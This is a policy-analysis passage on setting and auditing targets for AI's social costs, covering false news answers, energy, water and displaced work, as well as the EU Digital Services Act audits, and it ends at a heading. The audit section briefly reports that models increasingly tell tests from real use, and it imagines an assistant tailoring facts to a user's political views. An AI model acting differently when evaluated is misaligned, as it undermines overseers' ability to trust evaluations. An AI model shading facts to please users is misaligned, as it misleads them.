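The company's allowances (A) equal the number of computations it performs (O), multiplied by a benchmark for the power needed per computation (B) and an adjustment (C) that might, for example, reward clean energy. Suppose O is 100, B is 2 and C is 1, so the company gets 200 allowances. The next year it performs 200 computations, and the regulator tightens the benchmark by 20 per cent, to 1.6. The company now gets 200 × 1.6 × 1 = 320 allowances, so the "cap" has risen by 60 per cent.

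Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would perform fewer computations under their scheme than without it. But the proof treats each company's allowances as fixed, while the formula increases them with use. The formula also measures use in computations, so a company that needs ten computations for an answer its rival produces with one gets ten times as many allowances. The scheme therefore rewards efficient chips but not efficient models.

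They let allowances grow with good reason, to stop companies from moving abroad or turning customers away. A true cap also raises the question of who gets the allowances. If each company gets 90 per cent of its past emissions, a wasteful company that emitted 100 gets 90, while an efficient rival that emitted 50 for the same output gets only 45.

A target must limit the total when the harm depends on the total, as with water drawn from one aquifer. For false answers, it is better to limit the rate and also monitor the total.

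### One provider or the whole sector

A limit on one provider makes it clear who has to act. But ten data centres can each stay within their limits and together empty an aquifer. A limit on the whole sector prevents this only if someone divides it among the companies, because each would prefer the others to make the cuts.

For harms that don't share a physical limit, a common minimum standard is a good compromise. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes one for dangerous capabilities, under which all companies would measure in the same way and any company could be stricter. Of two models released in April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated attack on a company network in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5's result triggered a threshold in OpenAI's framework, but Mythos Preview's higher success rate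 triggered none because Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks.

Without a common standard, companies may also judge themselves against each other. Stelling and colleagues found clauses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks that let each company consider how much risk it adds beyond what competitors already cause. If four providers offer equally unreliable news answers, each can truthfully say that its users would get no more reliable answers elsewhere, and none has to improve.

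Trading allowances can be a cheap way to divide a sector's limit among companies, because those that can cut at low cost sell allowances to the rest. This works for carbon because a tonne does the same damage wherever it is emitted. Williams shows in *Prices vs Quantities vs Tradable Quantities* that fixed limits may be more efficient when the things regulated are not perfect substitutes. If a data centre in a dry valley buys water allowances from one beside a large river, total use stays the same but the valley's wells may run dry. Water therefore needs a separate limit for each river basin or aquifer.

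### Fixed limit or price

A regulator who knew every cost and benefit could get the same result from a limit or a price. But when the regulator is unsure what reductions will cost, a limit fixes the amount of harm at an uncertain cost, while a price fixes the cost of the last unit of reduction without determining how much harm remains.

Weitzman derived a formula for which mistake is worse:

Δ = σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

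- Δ is the expected advantage of a price over a limit. If it is negative, the limit is better.
- σ² is the variance of marginal cost, the cost of one more unit of reduction. It measures how wrong the regulator's estimate is likely to be.
- C″ is how much marginal cost rises with each further unit, and is positive.
- B″ is how much the benefit of one more unit changes with each further unit. It is negative or zero, because the first reductions usually prevent the worst damage.

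Since σ² and C″² are positive, the sign depends only on B″ + C″. A price is better if marginal cost rises faster than marginal benefit falls.

Take carbon first. Suppose the marginal cost of avoiding q tonnes is $2q, but may turn out $20 higher or lower with equal probability. Then C″ is 2 and σ² is 20² = 400. Every tonne does $100 of harm, so B″ is 0, and the regulator's best guess is a cut of 50 tonnes. The formula gives

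Δ = 400 × (0 + 2) / (2 × 2²) = $100.

If costs turn out $20 per tonne lower, the right cut is 60 tonnes. A company that has to pay $100 per tonne will cut 60, but a company under a fixed limit will stop at 50 and miss ½ × 10 × 20 = $100 of net benefit. If costs turn out $20 per tonne higher, the right cut is 40 tonnes, and the limit wastes $100 by forcing the company to cut 50.

Now suppose the units are water saved from an aquifer, with the same costs. The benefit of one more unit is $200 at 40 units, $100 at 50 and nothing at 60, so B″ is −10:

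Δ = 400 × (−10 + 2) / (2 × 2²) = −$400.

If costs are high, a $100 charge would lead the company to save only 40 units, although the next ten are worth between $100 and $200 each. The fixed limit is now better. A local grid near its capacity is similar, since a little extra demand does no harm until it causes a power cut.

Uncertainty about the damage doesn't appear in the formula, because it makes a price and a limit worse by the same amount. The exception is when damage and cost rise together. On a very hot afternoon, for example, it may be expensive for a data centre to use less power just when a reduction would help the grid most. A price would then produce the smallest cut at the worst time, which strengthens the case for a limit.

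The case for a price is stronger when there are many companies, because those with the lowest costs will make the largest cuts. In Weitzman's extended formula, if ten data centres share the aquifer and their costs vary independently, Δ changes from −$400 to +$50, which makes the price better. But data centres buy similar chips and cooling equipment, so their costs probably move together. In this example, a correlation above about 0.11 makes the limit better again. *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions* (Weitzman, 2019) extends the original rule to governments whose pollution affects each other. If their cost uncertainties are independent, each government should still choose by comparing its own slopes.

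The formula leaves out the cost of monitoring, which matters more for false answers. To charge for each false answer, a regulator has to estimate how many there were, and any sampling error changes the amount charged, whereas enforcing a limit only requires deciding whether it was met.

### Four ways to choose the level

Consider an assistant with 100 million monthly users, each of whom asks 100 questions a month. If 2 per cent of the questions are about the news, the assistant gives 2.4 billion news answers a year. Suppose 5 per cent of these contain a serious falsehood about a named person or news outlet, and one in 50 of these false answers takes up half an hour of an outsider's time, worth $10. The average cost is then 20 cents per false answer.

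Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm as the number of events, times the probability that each does harm, times the average harm. For the assistant, that is

2.4 billion × 5% × $0.20 = $24 million a year.

They then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. If people would otherwise have used a search engine that misled them 3 per cent of the time, the baseline is $14.4 million and the assistant adds $9.6 million. Expected harm measures the stakes without determining how much harm is acceptable.

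A regulator can get a first answer by comparing the harm with one that people already accept. Comparison with the search engine suggests a limit of 3 per cent. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, also recommend judging increases in risk against a suitable base case. But people may put up with the existing harm only because nobody has fixed it, and a limit that lets every new product be as bad as the last one doesn't require any improvement.

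Cost-benefit analysis compares the cost of each further reduction with the harm it prevents. Each percentage point is 24 million false answers, or $4.8 million of harm. Suppose reducing the rate from 5 to 4 per cent costs $1 million a year, from 4 to 3 another $3 million, and from 3 to 2 another $9 million. The calculation supports a limit of 3 per cent, because the next point would cost more than it saves. But if a false answer does 40 cents of damage rather than 20, each point is worth $9.6 million and the limit should be 2 per cent. A disproportion factor of 2, such as HSE uses for low risks to the public, has the same effect. Uncertainty about damage therefore strongly affects where to set the limit, even though it usually doesn't affect the choice between a limit and a price.

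Calculations also can't determine whether a false accusation that wastes one person's time should count for more than the same amount of wasted time spread over thousands of people. Raman and colleagues recommend public deliberation among different groups, and drew on a roundtable and a workshop with people from universities, companies, civil society and government. But someone who loses half an hour a year has little reason to attend such meetings, while a provider can send staff. A randomly selected panel of citizens would represent outsiders better. The panel could choose between 2 and 3 per cent after the analysts explain how they arrived at each figure.

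### What the companies say they will accept

AI companies have seldom made this choice explicitly, even for catastrophic harm. Stelling and colleagues assessed the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18 per cent. On defining risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company is willing to accept, Meta scored 22 per cent, OpenAI 16 and xAI 13, while the others scored below 10.

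No company stated both how severe a harm it would accept and how likely. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't give an acceptable probability. Its framework could be consistent with a chance of one in 100 or one in a million. None of the companies documented how it had set its tolerance, and almost none reported asking outsiders for guidance.

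The scores depend on the researchers' judgment and cover only published frameworks, so a company with good private practices could score badly. The researchers' organisation, SaferAI, also helped write the framework of G42, which came third overall. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that they scored. Even so, a reader can easily check whether a framework contains a number for acceptable risk.

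Much of the method for catastrophic risks also applies to everyday harm, including the expected-harm formula, the baseline without AI and the common minimum standard. It may even work better for everyday harm, where some of the data are easier to collect. To measure false answers, for example, a regulator can count the answers an AI gives and check a sample. By contrast, Anterola and colleagues had too little evidence to calculate a threshold for biological weapons, and they supplied many of the inputs for cyberattacks themselves. They estimated that public access to a highly capable model could add $67.9 billion a year in cyber damage, about 73 per cent of it from simple, frequent attacks such as phishing. The estimate ignores AI's help to defenders, and they describe the large share from simple attacks as a modelling choice.

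A threshold that triggers a halt works less well for everyday harms than for catastrophic risks. Raman and colleagues extend the idea of intolerable risk to gradual harms such as discrimination and lost work, but it would be odd to withdraw an assistant because its false-answer rate was 3.1 per cent and allow it at 2.9. Regulators can also set a provisional limit on everyday harm and change it after a year as they learn, whereas a limit on catastrophic risk needs a wide safety margin from the start.

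### The 2°C comparison

Some people want a single number for AI like the 2°C limit on global warming. Nardo (2023) proposed in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* that the computing used to train the largest models should grow by no more than 0.2 orders of magnitude, or about 58 per cent, a year. Nardo attached no policy or justification to the number so that people who disagreed about both could still support it.

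Nardo also fixed the starting point at 1 January 2022. If the baseline were the day of the agreement, anyone who wanted a looser limit would have a reason to delay. At the growth rate Nardo reported, starting one year later would have roughly doubled the limit for every later year. Targets for social costs also need a fixed starting date, because otherwise a provider could let its error rate rise before negotiations and then take credit for bringing it down.

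The comparison with a carbon budget fails for most of these harms because they have no common unit. Warming depends on the total carbon dioxide emitted, so scientists can calculate how much more can be emitted within a given temperature limit, and governments can divide that amount. Lost wages, dry wells and hours spent checking false answers can't be added together in this way, and no known natural threshold corresponds to a target of 3 per cent of news answers.

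The climate target has a mixed record. In September 2026, the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) found no realistic way to avoid exceeding 1.5°C, the stricter goal in the Paris Agreement. Health Policy Watch's *World has missed 1.5C warming target, UN declares* reports that staying below 1.5°C would mean emitting no more than 130 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2026 onward. At about 40 billion tonnes a year, the world will use that up in just over three years. WRI's *UNEP Report Warns World is Soon to Exceed 1.5°C* (2026) says temperatures could still come back down, but only with aggressive emissions cuts and large-scale carbon removal.

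But the target may have been useful even though it was missed. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reports that the world was heading for about 4°C of warming when countries signed the Paris Agreement, compared with 2.8°C under current policies. The target may have contributed to the drop, though clean energy also became much cheaper. Some progress can also come from changes in measurement. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* attributes 0.1°C of that year's improvement to updated methods.

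Perlo (2025) notes in *After Paris* that countries needed 21 years of annual conferences to reach the Paris Agreement, and that its central emission cuts are not binding. Only a few countries, mainly the United States and China, control the most advanced AI, so fewer parties would have to agree, but those two are military rivals. For social costs, the useful lessons are to set the baseline early and to turn any shared goal into duties for named companies.

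### How providers can game a target

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This could happen with a recent proposal for pacing AI development. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Jakub Pachocki suggested common limits based on perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower score is better. Developers would agree not to go below a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

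The score depends on how a model divides text into tokens, the short pieces it processes. If two models predict the same document equally well, each with a total error of 910, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,820, their errors per token are 0.70 and 0.50. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that someone could surely build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter "Z". Such a model would predict ordinary text badly and look weaker than it is.

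Limiting one stage of development also moves effort to another. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same error after the first stage but scored 127 and 149 on a capability scale. Much of the gain came from later training, which perplexity doesn't measure. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) agrees that this kind of measure is an excellent research tool, but says a complete system of limits would need to make up for its drawbacks. Pachocki himself proposed using it alongside other measurements.

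Providers could game targets for social costs in similar ways. The simplest is to train on the test questions. If a provider corrects its model's answers to 1,000 published questions, the share of false answers on the test may fall from 5 per cent to 1 per cent while the share in ordinary use hardly changes. Evaluators should draw new questions from real use for each test and keep them secret until it is over.

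A provider can just as easily improve its reported figures by changing the unit. Counting each step of an agent's task as a prompt lowers the reported energy per prompt, and a similar change lowers the reported error rate. If 5 of 100 news answers are false and the assistant adds two harmless follow-up messages to each, the provider can count 300 answers and report an error rate of 1.7 per cent. The target has to define an answer as everything the assistant says in response to one question.

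A provider can also move computation abroad, which Bornstein and Bedi call "AI leakage". Suppose it moves 400 GWh a year from a grid that emits 300 grams of carbon dioxide per kWh to one that emits 700. Its domestic emissions fall by 120,000 tonnes a year, but global emissions rise by 160,000 tonnes. A carbon target should therefore cover computing anywhere in the world. If the target is meant to protect a strained local grid, however, moving the work to a place with spare capacity is a good way to comply.

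### A target set for one assistant

The table applies these choices to the assistant with 100 million monthly users. All the levels are illustrative.

| Harm | Indicator | 2026 baseline | Limit and date | Responsible | If missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False news answers | Share with a serious falsehood about a named person or outlet, and the yearly number | 5%, or 120 million | 4% in 2027 and 3% in 2028, with a review above 120 million a year | Provider | A penalty for the rate, or a review for the number |
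| Energy | Power drawn from a strained grid in its 100 busiest hours, including rented computers | 10 MW | 8 MW in 2028 | Provider | The grid operator holds supply to 8 MW in those hours |
| Displaced work | Share of former earnings that displaced workers in highly exposed jobs have regained after two years, including support | 75% | At least 85% in 2029 | Labour ministry, using the provider's figures on use by occupation | The ministry raises wage insurance |

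The assistant uses about 260 GWh a year, or 30 MW on average, including 50 GWh for training and an average of 1.74 Wh per answer. The example assumes that a third of this electricity comes from a strained grid. The provider could meet the limit by scheduling training for hours when electricity demand is lower. A carbon price would cover the emissions separately. The last line makes the ministry responsible because no provider can control what happens to its customers' former staff. The provider still has to publish how people use its product.

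To check the first line, evaluators need a large enough sample. For an expected rate p and a margin of error d, the usual formula at 95 per cent confidence is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d².

With p = 5% and d = 1 percentage point, n is about 1,825 answers. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

The target also has to state whether the provider must show that it complied or the regulator must prove a violation. If the limit is 4 per cent and the evaluators check 1,825 answers, the provider can show compliance only with a measured rate of about 3.2 per cent or less, and the regulator can prove a violation only with a rate of about 5 per cent or more. The provider should have to show compliance, because outsiders bear the harm and the provider can pay for a larger sample.

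Rare harms require far larger samples. If a test finds no failures in n answers, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence. Showing that a harm occurs less than once in 100,000 answers therefore requires 300,000 answers without a failure. Checking them at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 people working for a year. A limit this low is realistic only if software can do most of the checking.

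A confidence rule can also give less protection against noisy results than it seems to. Anterola and colleagues want their lowest cyber threshold to apply when the lower end of the confidence range for a model's success rate is above zero, so that a single noisy result can't trigger it. But with the method they chose, even one success puts the lower end above zero. For one success in ten attempts, it is about 0.25 per cent. To require more than one success, they would need to set the cutoff for the lower end above zero.

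### A year in which the rate falls and the harm grows

Suppose the assistant becomes more popular in 2027 and the provider steadily improves it. For simplicity, assume the samples give the exact rates.

| Period | News answers | False share | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average quarter of 2026 | 600 million | 5.0% | 30.0 million |
| First quarter of 2027 | 700 million | 4.8% | 33.6 million |
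| Second quarter | 800 million | 4.3% | 34.4 million |
| Third quarter | 1,000 million | 3.8% | 38.0 million |
| Fourth quarter | 1,100 million | 3.4% | 37.4 million |
| All of 2027 | 3,600 million | 4.0% | 143.4 million |

The provider meets its 4 per cent limit for the year, and its rate of false answers falls every quarter. But use grows by half, so the number of false answers rises by almost 20 per cent. If one in 50 still takes up half an hour of an outsider's time, the time lost grows from 1.2 million hours to more than 1.4 million. To keep false answers at 120 million, the provider would have needed a rate of 3.3 per cent.

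The yearly number passes 120 million in early November and triggers the review. An automatic penalty would be unfair if the extra 1.2 billion answers went to people who had switched from a rival whose false-answer rate was 6 per cent. They would have received 72 million false answers there, compared with about 48 million from this assistant, so the switch would have reduced the sector's total. But if people would not otherwise have asked those questions, all 48 million are additional, and the regulator should bring forward the 3 per cent limit.

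## Auditing providers' claims and conduct

The review in that example depends on the provider's own count of its false answers, and the provider has an incentive to report a low number. The usual remedy is an audit, in which someone independent checks the provider's claims or conduct against stated criteria. Auditing of AI's social costs has barely begun. Most providers publish too little for anyone to check, and the first law to require such audits of a chatbot provider will not apply to ChatGPT until January 2027.

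### What providers disclose now

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) examined 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 later sources, mostly independent studies and public rankings. It covered seven topics: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. A report scored 0 on a topic it left out, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little about the method, and 3 for enough detail to interpret the results. Developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third-party sources.

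The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers found outside studies by searching for each topic, so the collection included only studies with something to report, while a developer got a zero for every topic it omitted. A developer that described its energy use fully and ignored the other six topics would average 3 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.43, but an outside study with only the same energy results would apparently score 3. Still, the developers' scores are low even without the comparison. Companies' reports at release averaged only 0.56, which is between no mention and a vague mention.

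Environmental reporting has declined the most clearly. Its average score fell from 2.25 for the four models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for the 11 released in the third quarter of 2025. The mix of developers changed over those years, but reporting also became less detailed across successive models from the same developer.

Researchers interviewed ten people who worked for developers to find out why companies' reporting on social impacts has gaps. One explained that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad" on the environment, so they report nothing. Another said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Developers paid most attention to sensitive content, where a bad result can quickly embarrass them. Some gaps exist because nobody has a reliable method for assessing privacy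 or the treatment of data workers, but that can't explain why developers stopped reporting their energy use.

The scores measure how much detail a report contains, not whether it is correct, so a wrong figure with a full description of the method would still earn a 3. Some of the researchers disclose that they had worked on models or evaluations in the study. More importantly for safety targets, the study excludes effects on society as a whole, including inequality, employment and trust, and none of its seven topics is factual accuracy. Of the costs for which this report considers targets, the study is therefore directly relevant only to energy and carbon.

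Official reviews don't fill the gap. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts but narrowed its scope to risks from the most advanced models. It still covers effects on work but no longer covers the environment, bias or privacy, which the previous edition included.

### An audit step by step

Suppose the provider of the assistant with 100 million monthly users reports that 2.9 per cent of its news answers in 2028 contained a serious falsehood, just under the limit of 3 per cent. An auditor first defines a news answer and a serious falsehood, and settles who will decide doubtful cases, before seeing any results. If 58 of 2,000 answers are clearly false and another 20 are doubtful, the rate is 2.9 per cent without the doubtful answers and 3.9 per cent with them. A provider that settles the definition afterwards has an incentive to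 choose the one that keeps it under the limit.

The auditor then needs access to the records and some way to tell whether they are complete. Suppose the provider hands over logs of 4.5 billion news answers, but its servers delivered 5 billion. The other 500 million went out through a partner's app, where 6 per cent were false. The true rate is

(4.5 billion × 2.9% + 0.5 billion × 6%) ÷ 5 billion ≈ 3.2%,

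which breaks the limit even though every answer in the logs is genuine. Comparing the logs with a separate record, such as the bills for computing, would reveal the missing answers.

The auditor should then draw a sample of answers without the provider's help. The sample has to cover the whole year, because answers from a quiet week in August are poor evidence of how the system performs during an election campaign. It must also include extra answers in less common languages. If only 5 per cent of answers are in such languages, a random sample of 2,000 would contain about 100 of them, too few for a precise estimate. The auditor can take 500 instead and give each one less weight in the overall rate.

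Testing means checking the claim through the auditor's own work. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) lists the techniques that accountants use under an international standard called ISAE 3000: inspecting records, watching a procedure, questioning staff, asking third parties for confirmation, and repeating the procedure. The last is the most useful here. The auditor's own fact-checkers can judge the sampled answers without knowing the provider's verdicts, then ask the assistant new questions from ordinary accounts that the provider can't recognise as the auditor's. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so artificial questions alone are not enough.

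The auditor looks for causes by changing one thing at a time. For example, the auditor might ask 400 questions as a new user and the same 400 after expressing strong political views to the assistant. If 12 answers are false in the first case and 28 in the second, the error rates are 3 and 7 per cent. The standard error of the difference is about 1.5 percentage points, so a 4-point gap is unlikely to be chance. The assistant is probably adapting its factual answers to the user, which a better search engine wouldn't fix.

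The report should give the result, its margin of error and anything the auditor could not examine. Some months later the auditor tests again with new questions to see whether the remedy worked and whether the assistant now refuses more questions.

### What only the provider knows

These steps work best for auditing false answers, because the provider controls both the product and the records. Audits of energy use require engineers more than fact-checkers, and audits of the effects on work can verify only a small part of the information needed for a target.

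| Harm | What the auditor checks | What only the provider can supply | What others hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| False content | Answers in real use, refusals, and whether the provider recognises its own images | Complete logs, model versions and records of blocked requests | Hours spent checking, held by editors, courts and software projects |
| Lost work | Whether the published figures on use by occupation match the logs | Which tasks users hand over, and how often | Hires, departures and pay, held by employers and payroll companies |
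| Energy, carbon and water | Meter readings, and how the provider divides them between products and training | The share of each data centre that runs its models | Grid costs, held by utilities, and water levels, held by local authorities |

For lost work, the most that an audit of a provider can do is tell a labour ministry which occupations to watch.

Sometimes the provider lacks the information too. A developer interviewed by Reuel and colleagues said that some suppliers of rented computing won't disclose even the zip code of their data centre. Without a location, nobody can work out which power grid and river basin the data centre draws on. The right to audit must therefore extend to the provider's suppliers, most easily through a condition in their contracts.

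### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to come under the Act's strictest rules, which apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its search function averaged about 159 million such users in the six months to March 2026, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026).

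Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year. It must also do so before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks (Slaughter and May, *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, 2026). ChatGPT changes often, so this could mean frequent assessments. Article 35 requires OpenAI to reduce the risks it finds, and Article 37 requires it to hire an independent auditor at least once a year and publish the report.

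Article 40 lets anyone studying systemic risks use data that is publicly accessible on the service, and lets researchers vetted by regulators request internal data. Access to public data is much less useful for studying a chatbot than a social network. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, Belli (2026), who co-founded a machine-learning ethics team at Twitter, points out that only the user and the company can see a chat. To study chats from outside, researchers have to persuade users to donate them.

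A legal right to internal data is still better than voluntary access, which companies can withdraw. Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers in 2021, Twitter ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring its networks, in 2024. Vetted researchers at AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, are already using Article 40 to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

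OpenAI must meet its duties within four months, "by January 2027", according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. Hajdari's date, the end of November 2026, is too early, because four months from 31 August end on 31 December. The first 19 services that the Commission designated took on their duties in August 2023, and their audit reports fell due about a year later, according to IEU Monitoring (2025). The services published the reports at the end of 2024. On the same timetable, ChatGPT's first audit would be due around January 2028 and public that spring.

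It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, gives the example of an election, where the Act should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to list the candidates, but perhaps not when they go on to discuss whom to vote for. But the alternative label, "platform", might have implied that the model's answers were somebody else's content, because platforms generally aren't liable for what their users post.

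Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the chat function could still fall under the Act through Article 34, which covers a service's "related systems". But they note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. I think the wider reading is better, because OpenAI decides when ChatGPT searches the web. If the Act covered only answers that use search, the company could move answers outside it by making ChatGPT search less often, and a model is more likely to invent a court case when it answers from memory.

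The Act also leaves out much of what a target for social costs should cover. The Commission's list of systemic risks consists of illegal content and negative effects on minors, physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. It omits jobs, carbon, water and the hours that editors spend on worthless submissions. The Act concerns risks from the design and functioning of an online service, so it probably doesn't cover exhaust from a data centre's turbines, even if the exhaust affects physical well-being. OpenAI could therefore pass every DSA audit without anyone checking its electricity use.

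### Lessons from the platform audits

The audits of social networks, online shops and search engines show how such a regime can disappoint. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that the accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. According to Gjorgjiev (2026), every report except Wikipedia's contained negative conclusions, but X was the only company to receive any on the central duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. Auditors were apparently much more willing to fault companies on narrow duties than on broad ones.

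*Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that EY gave no conclusion on 14 provisions in its audit of Facebook, including those on risk assessment and mitigation. EY's reason was that the Commission was investigating Facebook and might have evidence EY hadn't seen. Holznagel sees no legal basis for these gaps. Withholding conclusions for this reason leaves out the provisions that most need auditing. An auditor can always state a conclusion on the evidence available at the time, even if a regulator might later contradict it.

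EY also avoided interpreting the law. It copied its criteria from the text of the Act and added Meta's own definitions, such as 72 hours for a "timely" response to complaints. If the assistant were audited this way, its provider could define a serious falsehood as one that a court has ruled defamatory, and the auditor would then confirm a false-answer rate of almost zero.

Testing was also thin. EY described inspecting "a submission" to check that Facebook confirms receipt of reports about illegal content. Campaigners had complained that when users turned off personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram, the setting didn't last. Anyone could have checked this by logging in again, but the auditor didn't mention it. Auditors also can't rely on what the systems display about themselves. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of TikTok accounts that had never posted a comment. For 34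 per cent of the videos shown to these accounts, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos".

One proposal is for auditors to simulate users and observe how the algorithm responds. The case for this is strong because the usual audit techniques come from financial accounting, where a control that works today will probably work tomorrow, which is less true of algorithms. However, small choices in a simulation, such as the length of a session, can change the result. EY declined to give any opinion on the design, operation or monitoring of YouTube's algorithms, an exclusion that would leave almost nothing to audit in a chatbot.

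A case outside social media shows what testing adds. In May 2026, the European Commission fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for a risk assessment that relied on general information about online retail (European Commission, 2026, *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act*). Testers working for the Commission had bought products on Temu as ordinary customers, and a very high percentage of the chargers they selected failed basic safety tests. Temu replied that the decision concerned its first assessment, from 2024, and did not reflect its current systems (Jahangir, 2026, *EU Tests Limits of Platform 'Risk Assessments' with €200 Million Temu Fine*). An AI provider could make the same objection with more justification, because it will have replaced its model after two years. Auditors of chatbots therefore need to keep the old version available or finish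 within months.

The first platform audits had no precedents to follow, but they gave the public more information than it had before. Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments* called them and the accompanying risk assessments the most comprehensive and independent analysis of these services so far. Even the copied definitions are useful, because critics can now argue that 72 hours is too long. Much of the trouble comes from the Act, which requires companies to assess broad risks "diligently" but doesn't say how much harm is too much. A safety target would be easier to audit, since it already contains an indicator and a limit.

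### Incident reports

Audits check for known problems, so they can miss new ones. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues that testing before release won't prevent every incident, because models can show unexpected abilities afterwards and people use them in so many settings. Public databases already collect some of these incidents, but the earlier analysis of 499 incidents showed that the databases depend heavily on the press and rarely record harms that build up slowly.

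Incident counts also don't measure how common a harm is, which Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* describes as a central weakness. If one assistant has 30 reported incidents in 3 billion answers and another has 20 in 500 million, the second has fewer reports but four times the rate. These rates are comparable only if people report the same share of incidents for both assistants.

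Two databases together can give a rough idea of how much is missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many of a second catch have marks. Suppose one database holds 300 incidents from a given year, another holds 200, and 60 appear in both. The second database has found 60 of the first one's 300, or a fifth. If it finds a fifth of all incidents, the total is

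200 ÷ (60 ÷ 300) = 1,000.

The databases contain only 440 different incidents between them, so more than half are missing. The method assumes that the databases collect incidents independently, but both include the cases that make the news. This increases the overlap, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

Better channels for reporting incidents would help. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, proposes combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and an easy way for the public to report, all with one classification system. The public channel matters most for social costs. A magazine editor overwhelmed by AI-written stories, for example, has no contract with any provider and nobody obvious to tell. In aviation, staff stop reporting when managers set a maximum number of incidents, so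 regulators that make reports mandatory should penalise providers for concealing incidents but not for reporting more of them.

Incident reports are useful for deciding what to audit next, but they are a poor measure of whether a provider has met a limit. A 10 per cent fall in reports may mean only that people have grown tired of filing them.

### Levels of assurance and common harm data

"Independently audited" can describe a few interviews or a year of tests. Accountants make the difference clear by stating a level of assurance. Under ISAE 3000, an auditor who gives limited assurance has found nothing to suggest that a claim is wrong, while one who gives reasonable assurance has enough evidence to conclude that it is right. Regulators could define similar levels for AI audits and tie each one to the evidence the auditor used.

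| Level | Evidence | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Documents and interviews | The provider has a procedure |
| 2 | Answers obtained through ordinary accounts | The product performed as claimed on the test questions |
| 3 | Complete logs or meter readings, with a sample the auditor chose | The reported rate or total is accurate for that period |
| 4 | Continuous access and experiments on new versions | The figure still holds after the product changes, and the causes are known |

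Most of the platform auditors' conclusions about systemic risks would rank at level 1. A limit with a penalty needs level 3, because a provider could fairly contest a penalty based on test questions alone. Level 4 is expensive and gives the auditor a lot of sensitive information, so regulators should probably reserve it for the largest providers or those that have already misreported. Companies will advertise that they passed an audit and leave the level in small print, so the published result should always state the level.

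Esmer and Ozel (2026) propose a standardized, independently verified system to track AI's harms in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, published in November 2026 while politicians in Washington were debating whether to slow AI development. Common definitions would be valuable because estimates of the energy used for one chatbot answer differ by a factor of about 100. Such a system could also use payroll records and official surveys to track lost work, which neither provider audits nor incident databases can measure.

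Governments could make the mistake of postponing everything else until measurement improves. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early can entrench rules that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data leaves people exposed. Provisional limits make the dilemma fairly mild for most social costs. It is harder for irreversible harms, such as an exhausted aquifer, where a cautious limit should come before the data are complete.

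### Who chooses the auditor

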